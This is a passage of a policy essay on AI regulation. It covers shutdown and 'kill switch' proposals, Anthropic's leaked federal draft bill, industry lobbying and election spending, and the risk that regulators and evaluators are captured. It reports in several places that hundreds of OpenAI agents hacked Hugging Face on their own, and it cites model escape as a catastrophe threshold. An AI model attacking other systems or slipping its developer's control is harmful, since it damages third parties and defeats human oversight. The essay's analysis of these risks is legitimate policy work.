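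Google, Meta and xAI have no known public position on the state's shutdown power, and neither do the trade groups that led the campaign against SB 1047. If the California Chamber of Commerce and Andreessen Horowitz have stayed silent, that is a change from 2024, when both attacked SB 1047 in detail. They may be waiting for the text of a bill, since the Chamber's strongest objections in 2024 were to specific liability clauses.

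Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, endorsed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed coordinated action. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to employees in favour of more independent evaluation. This is indirect evidence of how the rest of the industry views a shutdown duty, because supporting a slower pace or outside tests does not commit anyone to letting California turn off a model.

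Investors probably remain the most hostile. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that venture capitalists and founders at an October technology event in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. They had the same preference in 2024, and most of them did not own the agents that had attacked another company.

### The federal proposals

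A bipartisan group in the House proposed a shutdown power before Newsom did, introducing the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) describes the bill as a response to hacks by rogue models. Developers would have to be able to shut their systems down quickly, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. They would also have to report incidents to the government and prepare a series of responses, from slowing a system to stopping it completely.

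Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who supported the bill, used Anthropic as an example of why Congress should act. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), he found it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had needed an export law to hold back Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic did not immediately comment on the bill, which had stalled by September.

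The House also has the FRONTIER Act, written by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would let the government halt deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In September, a bipartisan Senate group debated a bill that would let the government block unsafe releases and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Congress then left for the elections without acting.

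In September, OpenAI again favored national rules, but this time it wanted them to bind developers. None of the federal bills it had supported in 2024 required companies to test their models. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted frontier models regulated and independently tested before release. OpenAI's representatives added that the labs needed independent auditors even if the government would not regulate.

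### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had meanwhile drafted its own federal bill and shown it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the details on 16 October, the day after Anthropic wrote to Newsom. The company confirmed the draft and told AFP that the bill would let the government block or deter dangerous uses of the most powerful models (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*).

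Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

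Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of this kind would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could suspend the model only by getting an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The draft barred every other federal agency from halting a model on its own authority.

The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, read one clause as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspended a model. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a collection of reactions by thezvi, includes his comments. If Calvin was right, the federal draft would have cancelled the power that Anthropic had offered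 California a day before the leak.

Calvin also objected to how hard it would be to get an order. The head of the agency would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give that explanation no special deference. Under the draft, the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer, but Calvin said it listed nothing to weigh against that harm. He concluded that the draft would protect the public less than existing law did.

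Other critics focused on the timing. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, asked how anyone could watch the Hugging Face attack and still think a proposal from June was enough. He quoted Anthropic's June framework, which said Congress should not displace state law unless its federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores considered the draft weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws. The blogger thezvi suspected Anthropic of trying to get states' powers removed while Republicans still controlled Congress.

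Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic for writing a bill when other frontier developers had not. But he thought the FRONTIER Act was stronger on shutdown powers and on letting officials write rules. He could see a case for weakening these powers if Anthropic did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic had reason to be wary, since the government had forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June.

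The draft put Anthropic "on the defensive", according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress would not vote for AI rules unless the bill also constrained regulation. He promised to revise the clauses on state law. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), Anthropic wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating "a lab's capacity to shut down a model".

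Cimino's wording could mean that a state may require a shutdown mechanism but may not order a developer to use it. His promise is also in tension with Anthropic's letter to Newsom, in which the company opposed a legal duty to build a mechanism for shutting down whole models.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline of legislation that was stricter than the October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it in-house. The government could block models that failed independent tests. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a more powerful successor. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, thought the proposal inadequate and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

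### Why did the companies' positions change?

OpenAI may have changed its mind because it learned something. In 2024, the risk of AI agents hacking another company on their own initiative was hypothetical, and NetChoice dismissed the harms in SB 1047 as "theoretical". By August 2026, OpenAI had caused such an attack. Its proposed amendments to SB 53 targeted this risk specifically, as one would expect if the accident had changed its beliefs. But OpenAI was probably improving its own monitoring anyway, so a law requiring that would have created little extra work for it.

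A change in beliefs is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI supported a shutdown duty. OpenAI knew about the attack by August, yet neither of the amendments it sought that month concerned shutdown. It proposed emergency shutdown mechanisms in October, after Newsom had asked the agency to study kill switches. By then, OpenAI may have been choosing between a shutdown duty it could help design and one written entirely by others.

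In 2024 OpenAI could oppose a state law by arguing that Congress should act. Two years later President Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as a "HOAX", so waiting for Congress could mean years without rules while the public grew more alarmed. OpenAI suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, and it still wanted California to work with a federal agency. It seems to have changed its mind more about how to reach a national standard than about whether to have one.

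The Associated Press cites experts who thought OpenAI and Anthropic were also seeking public favour before the midterm elections and their stock market listings. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for years. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought the companies were more comfortable talking about existential risk than about the harms AI was already causing, such as its use in war. Her argument explains why they would talk about catastrophe, but it explains less well why OpenAI would ask for a legal duty aimed at an accident that had already happened.

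Legal risk had also increased. In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. In 2024 companies could hope to avoid liability for catastrophes by defeating SB 1047, but Bonta sued without that law. Defeating a new safety bill would therefore not protect developers from every lawsuit, and a clear statute might at least help them understand what precautions a court would expect.

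It is hard to tell how much this influenced OpenAI. The lawsuit came three months after OpenAI asked for a stricter law, although its lawyers must have considered the possibility of a lawsuit as soon as they learned of the attack. Asking for a monitoring duty could help OpenAI argue that no such duty existed in July. It could also help Bonta, because it suggests that OpenAI thought monitoring was possible and necessary.

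The journalist Kelsey Piper thought Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch the flexibility to stop it at short notice. That explains Anthropic's draft better than fear of damages does, because Cimino said the draft preserved the states' ordinary liability law. Anthropic had made the same choice in 2024, when it preferred liability to state action before any harm. Piper's explanation also fits better than rising fear of AI, since a more frightened company should have wanted to make a dangerous model easier to stop.

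### What follows for 2024?

OpenAI's October letter and Clark's statement that most major labs can already shut down their systems both undermine the claim that a shutdown duty was impractical. Hosted models did not become easier to switch off between 2024 and 2026, and may have become harder, because agents now cooperate and reach other companies' systems. A developer that could accept the duty in 2026 could therefore probably have complied with it in 2024, at least for models on its own servers.

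That does not mean OpenAI would have endorsed the duty in 2024. At the time, it had not suffered a public accident, it still hoped for a federal law, and the governor had not signalled that he wanted a kill switch. Even in 2026, it has not endorsed a complete bill with SB 1047's penalties and liability.

SB 1047 also looks mild by comparison, because it left the shutdown decision to the developer, as OpenAI now recommends. The November report would give state officials a power closer to what opponents of SB 1047 often seemed to imagine when they attacked its kill switch. A developer choosing only between those two laws today would have good reason to prefer SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

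## How have AI companies used money and access to influence policy?

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each sent California proposals for stopping dangerous models and reported record spending on lobbying in Washington. OpenAI's president and some of the industry's investors had put far more money into that year's congressional elections, much of it to elect opponents of state AI laws. Anthropic, by contrast, paid for a campaign in favour of stricter rules.

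### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record between July and September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The older technology companies still tend to spend more, as UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) show:

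| Company | Recent spending | Earlier spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million, July–September 2026 | $640,000 in all of 2024 |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million, July–September 2026 | At least $50,000, July–September 2023 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million, July–September 2026 | $380,000 in all of 2023 |
| Google | Usually above $3 million a quarter | $3 million, July–September 2023 |
| Microsoft | At least $2 million every quarter since 2021 | $2.3 million, July–September 2023 |

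Meta was already spending $5.1 million a quarter on lobbying in 2023. But Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on privacy, tax, trade and competition, so it is hard to say how much of their spending concerns AI.

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on US lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*. Over nine months Anthropic therefore spent about $5.6 million, about 50% more than OpenAI. Anthropic asks for regulation more often than OpenAI does, so a large lobbying budget doesn't show that a company opposes rules.

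Some published totals for lobbying spending are doubtful. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI for the latest quarter at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from tax law and the others used the one in the lobbying statute. The tax definition also covers attempts to influence state legislation, which makes the companies harder to compare but does not explain why the published total is higher than the sum of their figures.

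Infobae also reports that Nvidia spent $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026. That would put its first-quarter spending at about $2.5 million, which cannot be right if the third quarter was its highest ever.

Much of this lobbying had little to do with safety rules. Anthropic reported contacting officials about children's online safety, export controls, and a bill that would make data centre developers pay the electricity costs they create. Nvidia's list included 6G networks and quantum computing. OpenAI's list was closer to the subject of SB 1047. It included cybersecurity tests for frontier models and safety oversight, but also copyright, as well as antitrust protection for companies that share information.

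Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the companies were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes her describing the support as "an affirmative government industrial policy". Stigler would have classed such lobbying as a request for subsidies.

### What the filings leave out

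A company has to disclose which bills and subjects it lobbied on, but not what it asked for. OpenAI could have lobbied for more safety oversight or for less. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that the filings cannot show a company's position on a particular clause, or whether its lobbying worked.

The federal filings also leave out most of the lobbying over SB 1047, because companies report their California lobbying to the state. Trade associations file under their own names. Companies report campaign donations separately and do not have to count research grants or most advertising aimed at the public as lobbying.

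Counting lobbyists has the opposite problem, because it includes too many people. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, industry groups hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. But "industry" here means any business. Axios found Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues among the organisations that listed AI in their filings that year. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that more than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as in 2023. Most of them presumably wanted to use AI, sell it or protect themselves from it, and had no view on shutdown duties.

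### Whose money was in the 2026 elections?

The largest AI group in the elections was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who want one national framework for AI and opposes those who want stronger state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025 and had more than $70 million left at the start of 2026, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. By comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have together spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, according to Infobae.

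Most of the known donors to Leading the Future were investors and executives. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole election cycle, and that Brockman and his wife Anna gave $50 million. Most of this money went to help Republicans, and the totals are not limited to donations to Leading the Future.

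Brockman's donations were not OpenAI's, although as its president he is hard to separate from the company. In September 2026, a month after OpenAI asked California for a stricter safety law, Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million to Leading the Future's network, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. He may have changed his mind about regulation along with his company, or thought the money was doing OpenAI more harm than good.

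Meta and Anthropic, by contrast, spent company money, which is better evidence of what a company wants. Meta set up two super PACs in 2025. One, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to candidates for state office across the country, and the other focused on California. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who want stricter AI rules.

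Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spent more than any of them, about $224 million on Republicans in Texas. He also owns other companies and has political aims well beyond AI, so counting all of this as AI money would be misleading.

The opponents of state laws had much more to spend than the supporters. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of having no regulation, which is an exaggeration given Anthropic's gift.

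### Which races did they target?

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign against him in November 2025, when he was running for Congress and Governor Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign his bill. The group called the bill "uninformed" and claimed it would help China win the race for AI leadership. Bores lost the Democratic primary. Scott Wiener was also running for Congress, in San Francisco, but the group did not target him first.

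Fox News, Miller and colleagues and the Daily Caller News Foundation give figures for several other races:

| Candidate | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Melissa Bean, Democrat, Illinois | Over $1 million for her from Leading the Future | Won the primary |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million for her from a Public First PAC | Won the primary |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Over $300,000 for him from Leading the Future | Won the general election |
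| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Over $500,000 for her from Leading the Future's network | Won the primary, lost the general election |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Over $500,000 for him from Leading the Future's network; over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI | Lost the general election |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California | Over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
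| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | Over $2 million for her from Leading the Future's network; a linked super PAC also backed her | Lost the general election |

Leading the Future spent most of its money on candidates who were already expected to win, so its dozens of winners are weak evidence of its influence. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost. A group that backs favourites may be trying to earn their goodwill, which would help it get meetings later, rather than to change who wins.

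One of the super PAC's favourites was Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California. It supported him in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Obernolte co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, so the group may be more hostile to state rules than to federal ones, though it may have supported him for other reasons.

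The industry's allies did badly in the elections. Democrats won the House after many of them campaigned against AI companies, and 56 percent of voters in exit polls called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. Culpepper's theory predicts that business will lose influence when voters pay this much attention. But there was also a national swing to the Democrats, and many of the voters who cared about AI were worried about data centres near their homes and did not necessarily have a view on kill switches.

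The spending may have had more effect on politicians who were not on the ballot. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, thought Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators into avoiding AI safety altogether. This effect would be hard to detect, because legislators would simply not introduce bills. Two weeks after the election, however, Newsom's administration in California proposed its strictest rules yet.

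### The campaign to override state laws

For the past two years, much of the industry has sought a federal law that would override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill.

OpenAI had already proposed in March that AI companies should get relief from regulation, including state laws, in return for cooperating with the federal government. After the moratorium failed, Meta, OpenAI and Google kept pressing Congress and the White House to block state rules. Microsoft had said in 2024 that it preferred a national law, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry. Anthropic was the exception, because Amodei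 publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard.

Supporting the moratorium suggested a desire for fewer rules more than a desire for consistent ones, because the moratorium didn't include a federal law. A company that dislikes complying with 50 different laws can reasonably argue for a single federal one.

The White House renewed its call for a ban on state AI rules in November 2025. Lau and colleagues report that Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, announced $10 million of advertising that month for a single federal law that would override state ones. Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI rules to the annual defence bill, but did not have the votes.

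President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

The administration kept pushing for a single federal framework in 2026, but by July the companies had still not persuaded Congress to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI then asked California for a stricter law, while Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would have overridden parts of state laws.

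The Democrats' victory probably makes preemption harder to pass unless it comes with strong federal duties. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

### Did companies say one thing and lobby for another?

Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Among other reports, they cite a 2023 article by Billy Perrigo of *TIME*, which reported that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called publicly for global regulation of AI.

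A company can sincerely want a law and still object to parts of it, so private requests for amendments are not necessarily dishonest. They are more serious when the company is trying to remove a duty it publicly claims to support. OpenAI's request came close to this, because the high-risk category carried most of the AI Act's demanding obligations. But Altman was calling for oversight of systems much more powerful than GPT-3, so his public position could be consistent with the request.

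Meta's praise for SB 53 is harder to defend because the company also lobbied in Washington against state AI laws. Either the praise was insincere, or Meta thought the law was good but that California should not have been allowed to pass it.

Anthropic had openly asked for a federal standard, but the public learned only from a leak how far its draft bill would override state laws. The leak gave critics a chance to object, and Anthropic promised changes. Private lobbying is usually harder to correct, because outsiders don't know what the company asked for.

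### What have researchers found about access?

Wei and colleagues asked their experts which channels of influence mattered most in American AI policy. They counted how many of the 17 interviews identified each one:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would let China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meeting legislators privately or over dinner |
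| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |
| Status | 7 | Politicians deferring to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |

Agenda-setting can settle a policy debate before anyone drafts a bill. Some of the experts worried that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would become the default model for legislation. To some extent they have, because SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks. This could also have happened without lobbying, since legislators often start with what companies already do.

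Only three interviews discussed companies using regulation to hurt their competitors. One expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

The interview counts show which channels a small group of experts thought were important, not how well each channel works. The experts were not a random sample, and about a third of the interviews were with academics and other researchers, who may notice the industry's influence on research more than its influence elsewhere. The interviews also took place before Leading the Future existed, so donations would probably rank higher today.

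A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), used news coverage instead of interviews. It lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The mechanisms include lobbying, retaliating against whistleblowers, exaggerating what AI can do, and breaking existing laws. The most common justification for resisting rules, found in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

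These numbers depend heavily on which articles the team read. It drew 25 from a collection its own members had assembled and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the team's own articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 cases they did not agree on a single mechanism. They settled differences by discussion and dropped any instances they still disagreed on.

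The list of mechanisms is also very broad. A company that exaggerates its product's abilities may mislead regulators, but it may only be advertising. Breaking copyright law is not a way of influencing policy, although a company might hope that legislators will later legalise what it has done. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they conclude that governments should treat it as an emergency. A count of news reports cannot justify that conclusion.

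*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked at a more public form of access. American agencies usually have to invite comments before they make a rule, and anyone can respond. Some scholars fear that companies use this process for "information capture", submitting so much technical material that officials come to depend on them. The study used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI.

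Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

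This is evidence against information capture through public comments, but not against industry influence in general. A company that can meet officials privately has less need to write a well-referenced comment. A company may also know things about its own models that it can't support with a published source. The researchers could not tell what the cited websites contained or whether any of the comments changed a rule.

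Research on other subjects is mixed on whether companies' comments change agency rules. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text in response. Officials may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect the rule from a lawsuit.

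### Why influence is not proof of capture

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, lobbying records and donations can establish that companies intended and tried to change a policy, but not that the public lost out as a result. Sometimes the lobbying doesn't change the policy at all. Companies campaigned for the moratorium on state AI laws, for example, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously.

The executive order of December 2025 gave much of the industry what it wanted. But Trump had promised to leave AI alone and had his own reasons to attack laws passed by Democratic states, so he might have signed it anyway. Campaign donations can also seem to have changed a recipient's views when they did not. Leading the Future looks for candidates who already agree with it, and one expert in Wei and colleagues' study said companies do the same when they support academics.

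The rewrite of New York's RAISE Act is a stronger candidate for capture. Hochul proposed weakening the bill within weeks of Leading the Future's attack on its sponsor, and the final law omitted the release ban. But nobody has published evidence that the attack influenced her. The argument for matching California, which some people made without being paid to, may have persuaded her instead. People who think the release ban would have done more harm than good would regard the rewrite as lobbying that improved the law.

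## Are AI regulators and auditors likely to be captured?

A company that fails to stop a safety law can still weaken it by influencing the regulators and auditors who apply it. Nobody has yet shown that an AI regulator has been captured, and most are too new to judge. But many of the conditions that led to capture in other industries already exist in AI, and private auditors are more exposed to them than government agencies are.

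An overseer may depend on a company for information, hope to work there, or come to adopt its staff's point of view. A private auditor may also depend on the company for money.

### Who knows what the model can do?

A regulator that can't examine a model has to ask the developer about it, and the developer may answer honestly but still choose which questions to answer fully. Dickinson cites a legal scholar who thinks existing agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies, which is one reason they turn to the industry's experts.

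The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is especially exposed to capture because it tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, published that month. The Trump administration had its own reasons for dropping "safety" from the name, so the change may not have been a concession to industry.

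The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access, so three developers could delay its tests in 2024. The delay doesn't show that the institute was lenient with any developer.

The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents, test models and fine developers. But it still has to know what to ask for. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice, where they could explain early on what they considered feasible. This access did not get them everything they might have wanted, since the Code retained the commitment not to proceed with models whose risks were unacceptable.

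California's officials must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce SB 53, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules.

Outside evaluators also need the developer's employees to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff, regardless of who pays for the evaluation.

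### Changing jobs and thinking alike

An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it, but also a reason to be strict, because a company may want to hire someone who knows the rules well. Some evidence from another field supports the first possibility. The economists Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

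For AI, the evidence shows only that people move between AI companies and government work. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined the US institute in 2024, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, went to Anthropic the following year. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK institute. Tino Cuéllar helped lead the working group that advised Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, and by November 2026 he was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The working group had recommended outside evaluation of AI models, which Anthropic wanted, but many people who never worked for Anthropic wanted it too, so his move is poor evidence that the prospect of a job affected his advice.

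Governments could ban staff from moving between AI developers and regulators, but few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at a developer. A strict ban might leave an agency with independent staff who rely on developers for technical explanations.

The legal scholar James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" when officials adopt an industry's views because they admire its people or move in the same circles. Safety researchers at AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators often know each other, so an evaluator might trust a developer's assurances too readily. However, many of these researchers also believe that advanced AI is dangerous, which could make them stricter than an outsider.

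A shared outlook may also affect which harms an overseer looks for. CalMatters notes that the November 2026 report from Newsom's administration covered only catastrophic risks, leaving out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. According to the report, a system of qualified auditors would make those harms easier to test for later. The narrow scope fits cultural capture, but Newsom ordered the report after a series of cyberattacks, which explains the scope just as well.

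### What happens when companies pay their auditors?

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to undergo environmental audits but chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two cities, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. The researchers left 240 plants under the existing system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

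Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants.

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central payment might get weaker results.

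Repeat measurements would also be harder in AI. An inspector can check an auditor's report by putting an instrument in a chimney, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings where researchers ran the tests. A second evaluator who repeated the tests could therefore catch the first lying about a result, but might not notice if the first had chosen tests that the model was likely to pass.

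The conflict of interest may be worse in AI because evaluators have so few potential clients. An evaluator that offends one of five frontier developers may lose a fifth of its market, while an auditor who offended one plant in Gujarat could look for work at hundreds of others.

Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that evaluators were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies so that the companies would want to keep working with them. He didn't say that METR had ever changed a finding. Paying evaluators from another source would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because they would still want to be invited back.

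METR also needs access to expensive models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The model it used for the investigation came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR's report was still unflattering to OpenAI, finding that about 700 of its agents had taken part, but the attack would have been hard to play down because Hugging Face had already made it public. Soft pressure seems more likely to affect the wording of a routine evaluation that few people read.

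A large firm might be less dependent on any one developer. Accenture's evaluation contract with Anthropic is worth about $200 million a year, less than half a percent of Accenture's revenue. But the two companies also formed a partnership in December 2025 to sell Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's business clients. Accenture therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if it could afford to lose the evaluation contract.

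### What went wrong at Boeing?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let some engineers employed by manufacturers, including Boeing, do part of the certification on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft well, and the agency doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's final report in 2020 found that some of the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA had known about safety problems and failed to tell the agency. Boeing had also withheld from the FAA that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the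 engineers who represented the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. These decisions are closer to capture than the engineers' silence, because the managers had the relevant information and still sided with the company. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

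A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary reported in 2020, however, that the delegation system was generally sound and that the FAA could not do all the work alone. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, Boeing's influence was probably weak capture. It made certification less useful, but few people think flying would be safer without certification.

The closest AI equivalent to Boeing's engineers is the developer's own safety team, which assesses the company's models under SB 53 with no outside check. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation, so the developer can't threaten the evaluator's promotion, but it can decline to renew the contract. AI agencies are also in a weaker position than the FAA, which had decades of experience and the power to ground aircraft but still lost track of an important piece of software.

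In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf, and authorized penalties for manufacturers that interfere with their work. A state could apply similar rules to AI evaluators, but California has chosen a less strict approach.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

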